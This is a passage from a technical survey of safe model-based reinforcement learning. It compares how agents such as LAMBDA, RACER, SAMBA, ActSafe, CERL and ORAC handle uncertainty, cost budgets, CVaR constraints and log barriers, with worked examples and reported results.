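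Taking the largest reward estimate invites model exploitation on purpose. If one model predicts a high reward for some behaviour, the agent tries it, and the real outcome corrects the model. A wrong guess about reward wastes an episode, while a wrong guess about cost causes a collision, which is why LAMBDA is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. As and colleagues offer this combination as a conjecture, not a theorem. (ActSafe, a later agent, also pairs pessimism about cost with deliberate exploration.)

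The pessimistic estimate is a CVaR over the models. If each of the five models has probability 1/5, the worst fifth of the distribution is a single model, so the CVaR at level 1/5 is the largest of the five estimates. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same result. When the threshold η equals the largest estimate, there is no overshoot and the formula gives that estimate. Lowering η by one unit reduces the first term by 1 and increases the overshoot term by at least 5 × (1/5) × 1 = 1, so no lower value is possible. At level 2/5, the estimate in the example would be (31 + 16)/2 = 23.5, and the policy would pass.

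LAMBDA thus applies a risk level of 1/5 to its own ignorance and a risk level of 1 to chance. Its constraint on cost within each model is still a constraint on the mean. Robot B, with its 5 per cent chance of 400 unsafe steps, would still pass if all five models predicted its costs correctly. (In LAMBDA's pseudocode, each model supplies only one rollout per starting state, so the largest estimate also picks up some luck. This adds a little caution but doesn't amount to a chosen risk level.)

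Five draws are also few. The chance that at least one of them comes from the most pessimistic tenth of the distribution is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. LAMBDA draws again at each update, so such models do turn up during training, but no single update can count on them. Vignola and colleagues call such approximations to the worst case heuristic, and work out how many samples a guarantee needs. Their agent requires the policy to meet a tightened budget in every sampled model. If a single sample has a probability p of being close enough to the real environment, the number of samples M must satisfy

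M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)),

where δ is the acceptable chance that no sample is close enough, n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. If B²/2 + φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, three state variables need 59 samples and ten need about 66,000. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

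### How LAMBDA performed

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks from camera images, with a budget of 25 and five training runs per task. Training took one million steps for the three tasks with the Point or Car robot and a Goal objective, and two million for the others. The results are averages over ten test episodes:

| Task | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
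| Point Goal, level 1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| Point Goal, level 2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| Car Goal, level 1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| Point Push, level 1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| Point Button, level 1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| Doggo Goal, level 1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA's final policy met the budget on average in all six tasks, while none of the three model-free constrained methods in the comparison did. In Push, however, it hardly ever moved the box to the target. The solid box hides the target while the robot is pushing, and LAMBDA learned the task safely when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

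Averaged over the six tasks, LAMBDA's return was 1.53 times that of unconstrained PPO, but much of that advantage comes from the Doggo task, where PPO barely learned. Over the other five tasks, the ratio is 0.75. The method of Achiam and colleagues had a ratio of 0.98 on those five tasks but exceeded the budget in every one.

LAMBDA was not safe during training. Its cost rate exceeded 0.025, the rate that corresponds to the budget, in five of the six tasks. However, it needed far fewer steps than the model-free agents. In the first Goal task, it took about 34,000 unsafe steps. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a slightly lower cost rate but trained for ten million steps, which works out to about 285,000 unsafe steps.

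To test the value of optimism and pessimism, As and colleagues built a version of LAMBDA that averages the trajectories of the five sampled models. LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher reward than this version, which failed to learn the Button task. This supports using the models' disagreement, but the experiment changed the reward and cost estimates together, so it doesn't show how much of the safety came from pessimism about cost. LAMBDA is also cautious because its cost head gives extra weight to unsafe steps in training, since they are rare, and this tends to inflate the predicted cost in all five models.

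### Ensembles and evidential networks

The more common way to get several models is to train an ensemble, a set of networks with different starting weights and often different samples of the data. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. These differences should be larger where there is less data.

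LAMBDA keeps one set of weights for a whole rollout, whereas many ensemble methods pick a network at random for each step. Suppose half the networks drift 1 cm to the left per step and half drift 1 cm to the right. After 15 steps, a rollout with a single network is 15 cm off, but one that switches at random is typically only about 4 cm off, because the left and right drifts partly cancel out.

Switching also makes the environment look more random than it is. Frauenknecht and colleagues correct this with Infoprop. For a single state variable, let v be the variance of the environment's noise and u the variance due to disagreement. Infoprop keeps only a fraction K = v/(v + u) of each random deviation from the mean and adds new noise with variance (1 − K)v. The total variance is then K²(v + u) + (1 − K)v = v, so disagreement no longer adds to the randomness. Infoprop also keeps a running total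 of the information lost to disagreement, and ends a rollout when this total passes a limit or when disagreement at any one step is too high.

Frauenknecht and colleagues report that an agent using this method learned to race a small one-wheeled robot after 11 minutes of real experience and did better than a conventional controller. They also describe a safety filter that avoids both known failures and regions of high uncertainty. It reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that constrain expected cost. These agents work from physical measurements such as angles and speeds, not images.

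Agents with latent models can discard doubtful rollouts in a similar way. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds five small predictors to DreamerV3. It flags an imagined state if the predictors' disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the usual level for that step, and drops a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. The agent also gets a bonus for exploring where the predictors disagree. On a simulated highway, reward rose from 375 to 476 and distance from 391 to 502 metres. Crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but hardly changed per metre driven. Because the agent has no cost constraint, cleaner imagined data helped it drive further but not more safely. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) gives doubtful predictions less weight in training instead of dropping them.

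An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty with a single model. To predict a number, it usually outputs a mean, a noise variance and a quantity ν that acts like a count of relevant observations. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. If the noise variance is 4, the epistemic variance is 4 when ν = 1 and 0.04 when ν = 100. This avoids running several models, but the network has to learn from its training data which inputs should get a low ν.

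*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a network to TD-MPC2. The resulting agent, MUARL, plans under separate constraints on predicted cost and model uncertainty, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The abstract mentions no risk level for the cost constraint. In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's uncertainty estimate detected unfamiliar situations better than ensembles and another type of generative model did. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, MUARL met the constraints more often and had lower total cost than model-free and other model-based methods, with competitive reward.

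### Putting ignorance into the tail

LAMBDA treats uncertainty from limited data differently from randomness in the environment, whereas *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines both in a single CVaR. Its agent is model-free and has an ensemble of critics, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. The agent pools these distributions with equal weight and maximises the CVaR of the pooled return. There is no separate cost or budget, but a crash ends the episode and lowers the return.

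They prove that the CVaR of the pooled return is never higher than the average of the critics' own CVaRs, and that the difference is at most the average distance between each critic's tail and the pooled tail. For cost the direction reverses, so pooling can raise the estimate above that average but never lower it. Two examples with five models or critics show how the rules differ:

| Rule for combining five predictions | One predicts a 50% chance of cost 100, four predict zero | All predict a 5% chance of cost 400 |
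|---|---|---|
| Average of the means | 10 | 20 |
| Largest mean, as in LAMBDA | 50 | 20 |
| CVaR of the pooled distribution, α = 0.1 | 100 | 200 |

With a budget of 25, averaging accepts both policies, LAMBDA's rule rejects only the first, and the pooled CVaR rejects both. However, pooling dilutes a small risk that only one critic has learned. If one critic in five predicts a 5 per cent chance of a cost of 100 and the others predict no cost, the pooled chance is 1 per cent and the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, compared with 50 for that critic alone.

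RACER also begins with a low speed limit and raises it only as the CVaR of driving faster improves. Stachowicz and Levine compared it with soft actor-critic on a real car at one-tenth scale. RACER crashed or rolled over twice in training, against four times, and never at more than 2 metres per second. Its final speed was 3.32 metres per second, against 2.92. The counts are too small to prove much, but the simulations, with five training runs of 250,000 steps each, are more informative:

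| Failures during training | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 445 | 14 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without the adaptive limit | 108 | 152 | 26 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

Leaving out epistemic uncertainty increased failures by 65 to 109 per cent, although the figures for the running robot vary widely between runs. In one rollover, only one critic in the ensemble had predicted a possible failure, and the mean return stayed high while the CVaR fell. Settings around α = 0.1 worked well (*RACER* defines α the other way round, where this is 0.9), but performance dropped sharply at 0.05 and below.

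### The case against uncertainty as a risk signal

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports the opposite effect. In this simulation, penalising model uncertainty made a robot collide more often.

The robot crosses a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses distances with a 32-beam lidar and doesn't directly observe how the obstacles move. A collision ends the episode. Wang trained four world models on the same 200 episodes: one that adds a learned correction to a physics formula, one that is entirely learned, a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's, and an ensemble of three. The planner samples 50 action sequences of ten steps, predicts the outcome of each, and chooses the sequence with the lowest value of

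distance to the goal + weight × risk term (plus a small charge for large actions).

Without any risk term, better prediction did not produce better plans. The recurrent model had half the prediction error of the entirely learned model, but planning with them led to collisions in 12 and 14 per cent of 200 episodes, respectively. Wang's equivalence test ruled out differences in reward larger than 1 unit among the three single models. The ensemble had a smaller error than the entirely learned model but led to collisions in 38 per cent of episodes. The recurrent and entirely learned models were also equivalent with four other planners and with a different kind of observation, and an agent trained in imagination showed a similar pattern.

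Wang attributes this to errors that all candidate plans share. If an unseen obstacle makes the model wrong by the same amount about every plan, the planner still ranks the plans correctly. A correct ranking helps less when the agent also has a cost limit. If the model underestimates the cost of every plan by 10, plans with a true cost of up to 35 will pass a limit of 25.

The second experiment held the model and planner fixed and compared four risk terms. One was model uncertainty, measured by how much predictions of the next state differ. Another was the smallest distance to an obstacle along the plan, computed from the obstacles' current positions. A third was the time until the robot comes too close to one. The last was a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps to predict collisions. Each setting used the same 200 episodes:

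| Weight on the risk term | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Smallest distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Wang also measured how well the signals separate collision states from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty scored 0.60, the collision predictor 0.97 and the smallest distance 1.00.

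Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. An obstacle's effect is fairly predictable once the robot has seen it, so the models' predictions agree there. They differ more in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore leave open ground for a narrow passage whose walls it can predict well.

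The evidence that uncertainty is a worse signal than a collision predictor is strong. At a weight of 5, the collision rate was 34 per cent with the uncertainty penalty and 14 per cent with the predictor (paired test, p < 0.0001). The evidence that the uncertainty penalty caused extra collisions is weaker, because Wang reports no test of the 34 per cent rate against the 26 per cent baseline. Treating the two sets of 200 episodes as independent gives a difference of 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 17. The penalty therefore probably increased collisions, and it is very unlikely to have reduced them much. The comparison used only one planner; the tests with other planners measured prediction accuracy. Wang doesn't say which of the four models the comparison used, and the baseline matches none of the models' earlier collision rates.

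### What could reconcile the findings

The biggest difference is that only the uncertainty penalty could discourage a collision in Wang's planner, while LAMBDA and MUARL also predict cost and use uncertainty to make that prediction more cautious or to add a separate limit. If every model correctly predicts that a plan hits a wall, the models don't disagree, so Wang's uncertainty penalty is zero. In LAMBDA, all five cost estimates are high, so the largest is high too, and the agent avoids the wall. Wang's collision predictor is in effect a cost head, and its success supports the basic design of a constrained agent. The experiment doesn't test whether pessimism improves a cost head, which would require comparing the collision predictor alone with a cautious estimate from several such predictors.

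The agents also measure disagreement about different quantities. Wang measured it in predictions of the next state, where an irrelevant detail can count as much as a hazard. LAMBDA compares predicted costs, and RACER compares its critics' estimates of returns, which fall after a crash. With these two measures, disagreement about a detail counts only if it affects the predicted cost or return.

Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent can't see everything and the cost jumps suddenly, and accepts that uncertainty penalties work more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks. This may help explain the successes with physical measurements that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe. It doesn't explain LAMBDA's results, because in Safety Gym with camera input the agent also has a partial view and the cost also jumps suddenly. But LAMBDA kept collecting data and correcting its model, whereas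 Wang's models learned from a fixed set of episodes.

Ensemble disagreement may also be an unreliable sign of error in latent models. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs each, and added an ensemble of five predictors of the next latent state. They compared 50-step imagined rollouts with what happened when the simulator executed the same actions. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories seem to drift back towards states that are common in the training data, where the predictors agree, even though the robot in the simulator is somewhere else. The models also overestimated the reward.

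The same drift would be dangerous for a constrained agent if it affected cost. An agent that mostly avoids hazards has mostly safe states in its data, so a rollout that starts towards an unfamiliar hazard could drift back to safe states, and the model would predict low cost with low uncertainty. Berger and colleagues measured reward, not cost, and their rollouts were more than three times as long as LAMBDA's. LAMBDA also draws new weights for the whole world model instead of comparing predictors along one model's path. That may produce more useful disagreement, but all five models could still drift in the same direction. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that disagreement rose steadily during imagined rollouts, but their predictors had a different target, the encoding of the next image, and the result was an average over ordinary starting states.

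Designers can check for these problems before relying on an uncertainty estimate. Wang recommends comparing a proposed risk signal with recorded outcomes and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the separation score is below 0.65. The uncertainty penalty would have failed both tests. For an agent with a budget, designers can check more directly by counting how often the real average cost of new episodes, particularly those that begin in unfamiliar states, exceeds the agent's cautious estimate.

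## Choosing what to explore while the constraint holds

LAMBDA and the other agents described above mostly treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason for caution. But uncertainty also shows where new data would improve the model most, so many agents without a cost constraint seek it out. They give themselves an intrinsic reward, a bonus computed from their own model, for reaching states that the model predicts poorly.

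For a constrained agent, these two responses conflict. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) explains that an agent needs to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate world model, but it can avoid every violation only if it already knows all the hazards. An agent that stays within its cost budget collects little data near hazards, so a novelty bonus fades in safe places and stays high near hazards. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues mapped the entropy of the model's predictions, a common novelty score, for a simulated pendulum after 100 recorded steps and for a cart carrying a double pendulum after 500. The entropy was high mostly in the unsafe regions.

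An agent that never explores can miss better behavior that also satisfies the constraint. Suppose a robot knows a slow route around a group of pillars, and a faster route between them would also stay within the cost budget. With no data on the faster route, a cautious estimate puts its cost over budget. The robot therefore never takes that route or collects the data that would correct the estimate.

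### SAMBA: staying close to known data

SAMBA, an agent introduced by Cowen-Rivers and colleagues in 2020, changes what counts as worth exploring. It improves its policy on rollouts from a Gaussian process model, which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance is small near recorded data and large far from it. SAMBA works from physical measurements such as angles and speeds, so it has no latent state.

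On these rollouts, SAMBA tries to

minimise E[task loss] and maximise E[exploration score], subject to CVaR(total safety cost) ≤ d.

The method therefore constrains the tail of the cost distribution. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues use α for the fraction of outcomes outside the tail and give only a range for it, 0.5 to 1. If α instead means the worst fraction of outcomes, the risk level is between 0 and 0.5. At each update, the agent weights the gradients of the two objectives to make their combination as short as possible. The resulting direction improves both objectives unless their gradients are directly opposed. The agent handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

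The exploration score for a state and action x is

ζ(x) = average over i of KL( p(f(x) | all data except point i) ‖ p(f(x) | all data) ).

This leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction at x changes when one recorded point is removed from the model's data. Far from all the data, removing a point changes nothing, so the score is zero, but entropy is highest there.

Suppose the model's variance is 1 before any data, and each recording has a noise variance of 0.1. The agent has ten recordings at one place and a single recording at another, far away. Ignoring any shift in the predicted mean, the score is about 0.003 at the first place, because removing one of the ten recordings barely changes the variance. At the second place, removing the only recording raises the variance from 0.09 to 1, and the score is about 0.35. The score therefore favors places at the edge of the explored region,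 where the agent has few recordings, but not places beyond it.

The score does not measure danger. It favours safe exploration only if most of the recorded data are safe, and SAMBA relies on the CVaR constraint to keep them that way. SAMBA begins with a random policy, so its earliest data may include hazards.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested SAMBA on the pendulum, the double pendulum and a robot arm that reaches for a point in space. Each task has an unsafe region where the cost rises towards the centre. SPPILCO, the closest comparison, also uses a Gaussian process and a safety constraint but has no exploration score. The three figures in each cell are for the three tasks in that order:

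| Agent | Training steps | Training cost | Unsafe steps per 10,000 in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 1,600 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 10 / 54 / 230 | 1,500 / 850 / 1,200 |
| SPPILCO | 1,800 / 6,000 / 5,000 | 20 / 62 / 370 | 1,700 / 1,200 / 1,400 |
| PPO with a constraint | 1 million each | 65,000 / 68,000 / 290,000 | 1,700 / 1,000 / 1,500 |

SAMBA's training cost was less than a thousandth of constrained PPO's, but SPPILCO's was nearly as low, so most of the reduction comes from the learned model, and the exploration score adds a smaller improvement. The test results are averages over only three training runs.

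On the double pendulum, SAMBA was the only one of ten agents to meet the CVaR limit. On the reaching task, SAMBA and constrained PPO both met it, but SAMBA had the lowest return of all the agents tested, at −2.27, compared with −1.51 for constrained PPO and −0.26 for ordinary PPO.

SAMBA doesn't scale easily because its computation grows with the cube of the number of recorded points, even with a shortcut for the leave-one-out score. Ten times the data therefore takes a thousand times as long. That is manageable for 5,000 steps but not for the million or more that LAMBDA records.

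### ActSafe: seeking uncertainty within the budget

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach to novelty. Its agent seeks the states where its model is most uncertain, but only with policies that meet the budget under a pessimistic cost estimate. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and receives an intrinsic reward at each step equal to the size of the model's epistemic uncertainty. It then switches to the task reward and keeps the same constraint. The constraint limits mean cost under the worst of the plausible models, but doesn't limit the tail of the cost distribution.

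The first stage is there to enlarge the set of policies that the agent can show to be safe. Write P(π′) for the pessimistic cost of a policy π′ that is already in this set, and D(π, π′) for an upper limit on how much more a different policy π could cost. The agent may add π to the set if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

Suppose the budget is 25, the known policy has a true cost of 15 and a pessimistic cost of 24, and D is 5. The pessimistic cost plus D is 29, which is over budget, so the agent can't add the new policy. If more data on the known policy bring its pessimistic cost down to 16, the sum falls to 21 and the agent can add the new policy. The agent learns about untried behaviour by first becoming more certain about behaviour it knows to be safe. An agent that seeks only task reward has no reason to collect such data.

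D is far too conservative for long episodes because it allows for a different action at any one step, which could lead to the maximum cost at every later step. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, D stays below 5 only if, at a typical step, the change in action shifts the next state by less than about five millionths of the noise's standard deviation. The practical version of ActSafe therefore drops this rule and accepts any policy whose worst cost over the plausible models is at most d. Such a policy is still safe if the true dynamics are among those models.

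### What the theorem promises

The theorem applies to an idealised ActSafe in an environment where the agent observes the full state and knows the reward and cost functions. It assumes that

- the next state and the cost change at a limited rate as the state and action change, and every policy is continuous;
- the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has the same variance everywhere;
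- the agent starts with at least one policy that it knows to be within budget;
- the dynamics belong to a class of functions defined by a known kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, with a known bound on their complexity.

Under the last assumption, a Gaussian process is a calibrated model, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within a stated number of standard deviations of the model's mean prediction for every state, action and episode.

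Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the policy is at most d in every episode, including those spent exploring. Because the bound is on expected cost, the cost incurred in a single episode can still exceed d. The proof is by induction, starting from initial policies that are assumed safe. In each later episode, the pessimistic cost of a known policy is at least its true cost, because the true dynamics are among the plausible models, and D bounds the cost that the new policy could add. The new policy is therefore safe too, and the next addition can start from it.

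The theorem also guarantees that, after enough episodes, the agent's return is within ε of the best that it could reach by H successive enlargements of the initial safe set. The agent may never find a better policy that these enlargements can't reach. The number of episodes needed grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. For T = 1,000, T⁶ is 10¹⁸, so the theorem shows that learning finishes but gives no useful estimate of how many episodes it takes.

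In later work, Wendl and colleagues relax one of these conditions by showing how to extend the analysis of their own agent to reward and cost functions that it has to learn. They assume the same kind of regularity for these functions as for the dynamics, and the agent learns each function with a separate estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. The agent still explores safely, and its total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

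### ActSafe with Gaussian processes

The first experiments closely match the theorem's setting. ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes with a Gaussian-process model, then used the model to plan how to swing the pole up. The pendulum incurred a cost for turning too fast, and the cart for moving too far from the centre. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a version that uses only the model's mean prediction and with OPAX, an agent that explores for novelty without a constraint.

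ActSafe was the only one of the three methods that incurred no cost while exploring. On the pendulum, OPAX and ActSafe both covered the state space well, but OPAX repeatedly crossed the safety boundary. ActSafe's final reward was the lowest of the three.

The theorem does not strictly cover even these runs. The agent replaced the worst case over all plausible models with the worst of a limited number of sampled trajectories, and it enforced the constraint with a large penalty. The pendulum's budget was also exactly zero, and no policy could have an expected cost of zero under the theorem's unbounded Gaussian noise.

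### ActSafe with camera images

For camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, and the theorem doesn't apply because the agent doesn't see the full state, the cost jumps between 0 and 1, and nothing guarantees that the ensemble is calibrated. The agent also approximates the worst case by adding a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost at each step. As and colleagues tuned that multiple by hand. During exploration, the same disagreement both earns reward and uses up the cost budget. A policy with a predicted cost of 10 and a budget of 25 can seek disagreement until the penalty reaches 15.

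A neural network with random initial weights provides no basis for acting safely at the start of training. Every agent in the comparison therefore had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps (200 full episodes) with no safety requirement, which represented data collected under supervision. The claim of safe learning applies only after this period, which took up 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps.

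In Safety Gym, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three baselines: LAMBDA, a version of SafeDreamer, and the model-free method of Achiam and colleagues. Its return was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. The comparison used three tasks with the Point robot, a budget of 25 and ten training runs.

To test the exploration bonus on its own, As and colleagues removed the small rewards that normally guide the robot to its goal. With the bonus, ActSafe did much better in all three tasks than an agent that sought only the task reward, though it exceeded the budget once, in the Goal task. In a cart-pole task with similarly rare rewards, OPAX failed to learn after 1 million exploration steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. ActSafe needed only 1 million because the constraint confined it to a smaller region that contained the reward. A constraint can therefore speed up exploration, but only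 when the useful states are in the safe region.

In another test, the agent trained in a simulator for 300,000 steps instead of using the warm-up, then moved to a version of the environment with different motor gearing or floor damping. Without pessimism, or without the log-barrier method described below, it sometimes exceeded the budget after the move. The remaining violations depend on how closely the simulator matches the new environment and how pessimistic the agent is.

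Vignola and colleagues, from the same research group, developed a newer agent that explores using a constraint on epistemic uncertainty instead of a bonus, alongside its constraint on cost. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots.

### Log barriers: approaching the budget from inside

A pessimistic estimate is useful only if the policy update keeps it within the budget. With a Lagrange multiplier, the policy may exceed the budget and then return within it, and whenever it is over the budget, the agent may act in the real environment with an unsafe policy.

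A log barrier keeps the policy inside the budget at every update. The agent maximises

R(π) + η · ln(d − C(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches d. The gradient of this objective is

∇R − η/(d − C) · ∇C,

so η/(d − C) does the work of a Lagrange multiplier, but it rises before the policy reaches the budget. With η = 1 and d = 25, the weight on cost is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 0.2 at 20, 1 at 24 and 10 at 24.9.

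The barrier also makes the final policy more cautious than the budget of 25 requires. If reward and cost balance at a weight of 0.15, the policy settles where 1/(25 − C) = 0.15, at a cost of 18.3. Reducing η from 1 to 0.1 raises that cost to 24.3.

The gradient alone isn't enough, because a large step could jump over the barrier. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit each step so that it uses at most half of the remaining margin. From a cost of 15, the next policy can cost at most 20, the one after that 22.5, and so on. Write m for the margin d − C, θ for the slope of cost in the direction of the step, and M for a bound on how quickly that slope can change. The length of the step must be at most

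m / (2|θ| + √(mM)).

For m = 10, θ = 2 and M = 0.4, the limit is 10/(4 + 2) = 1.67. Cost can then rise by at most 1.67 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.67² = 3.9, which is within the allowed 5.

Usmanova and colleagues prove that every policy tried during learning meets the constraint with high probability. They assume a starting point strictly inside the budget, known bounds on slope and curvature, and cost measurements that are noisy but correct on average. They also assume that at any point near the boundary, some direction leads away from all the constraints at once.

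In general problems, the number of measurements needed grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the target error, so halving ε can take 128 times as many. The agent also needs more measurements near the boundary, because it divides by a small, noisy margin. One of the error terms grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about 16 times as many measurements to keep that term constant. In a world model, these measurements are imagined rollouts that need only computing time, but the model's bias breaks the assumption that they are right on average.

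### CERL and the comparison with a Lagrangian

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) applies this method in an agent called CERL, a forerunner of ActSafe. CERL trains an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, takes the highest mean cost that any of them predicts, and differentiates through the model that predicted it to get the cost gradient. The paper's printed objective subtracts the logarithm, which is correct for a loss but has the wrong sign for a reward. Like ActSafe, CERL constrains mean cost.

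The CERL experiments used the three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot and camera images, with extra obstacles and a cost budget of 25. CERL was the only agent that stayed within budget throughout training. LAMBDA and the model-free method of Achiam and colleagues each took about 1.5 million of the 5 million steps to get within budget. LAMBDA's final return was slightly higher than CERL's in the Goal task. "Within budget" refers to the median of five training runs, each measured by its average cost over ten episodes, so individual episodes and even some runs could have exceeded 25.

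That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the log barrier, because CERL also estimates uncertainty differently from LAMBDA. A later paper, *ACTSAFE*, isolates it by replacing the log barrier in its own agent with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian while keeping the warm-up data. The Lagrangian version exceeded the budget during learning, while the log-barrier version stayed within it with a slightly lower return.

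The barrier constrains only the predicted cost, so it does not protect against a hazard that every model in the ensemble misses. As and colleagues accept that the method's assumptions are hard to meet in practice and that CERL has no formal guarantee. CERL also does nothing to enlarge its set of safe policies, so it can get stuck with the slow route around the pillars. ActSafe's exploration stage addresses this limitation.

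### When caution stops exploration

Constraining the tail of cost makes this problem worse, because fewer policies meet the constraint. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. The long route always costs 4. The budget is 5 and α = 0.05.

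With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short route has a mean cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which meets a budget on the mean. Its CVaR is 20, so only the long route meets the budget on CVaR. In ten training runs, an agent that constrained the mean always took the short route. WCSAC, the model-free agent with a CVaR constraint described earlier, found the long route in six runs. In the others it took neither route, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped trying it.

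The remedy is an agent called ORAC, which adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC. ORAC uses this policy only to collect data. It has several critics for reward and for cost, and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty:

1. For reward, it takes the critics' average and adds a multiple of their standard deviation.
2. For cost, it takes the average of each quantile and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. It then computes the CVaR from these lowered quantiles.
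3. It shifts the action a limited distance in the direction that raises the optimistic reward and lowers the optimistic CVaR.

The weight on cost in step 3 is max(0, λ − (d − optimistic CVaR)), where λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier. If λ = 2 and d = 10, the weight is 1 when the optimistic CVaR is 9, and 4 when it is 12. The agent may therefore try an action that is within the cost limit on the optimistic estimate, and the resulting data correct that estimate. The shift declines to zero over training.

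In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs. With a 10 per cent chance of a guard, it succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. With so few runs, either difference between the agents could alone be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09 and p = 0.07), but both favour ORAC. A small bonus placed along the long route also helped both agents.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot, the budget was 10 for episodes of 400 steps, and each agent trained ten times:

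| Task and risk level | WCSAC return | ORAC return | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goal, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Button, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Button, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Most of these differences are well within the variation between runs. In the Button task at α = 0.5, the CVaR also depended on the amount of optimism about cost. Subtracting one standard deviation gave a CVaR of 9.6, but subtracting half a standard deviation (14.3) or one and a half (10.3) put it over budget. In a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC's return was −1,299 and WCSAC's was −1,418, and both met the CVaR budget of 720 at α = 0.05.

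When a cost is uncertain during exploration, ActSafe assumes it is high, which makes harm less likely but may lead it to miss a good policy. ORAC assumes the cost is low, so it may try an action whose true cost is well over budget. It is designed to reach a safe final policy, with no guarantee of safety during training.

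## Planning each action inside the model

Most of the agents described so far use imagination only to train a policy. When such an agent acts, its policy network reads the latent state and outputs an action without checking where that action leads. An agent can instead use the world model to choose each action. It imagines many sequences of actions from its present state, discards those with a predicted cost over budget, and searches the rest for one with a high return. It then executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Because each plan starts from a new observation, a prediction error in one plan doesn't carry over in full to the next.

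### The constrained cross-entropy method

A plan of 15 steps for a robot with two motors consists of 30 numbers, which is too many to search exhaustively. The cross-entropy method searches in rounds, and each round samples more densely where the previous one found good plans. The constrained version works as follows:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution (a mean and a spread) for each action in the next H steps.
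2. Draw N action sequences from it.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the world model and add up its predicted reward and cost.
4. Put the sequences whose cost is within the limit in a safe set.
5. If the safe set is large enough, choose the k safe sequences with the highest return. If it is too small, ignore return and choose the k sequences with the lowest cost.
6. Set the mean and spread to those of the chosen sequences, called the elites.
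7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a few times, then execute the first action of the result.

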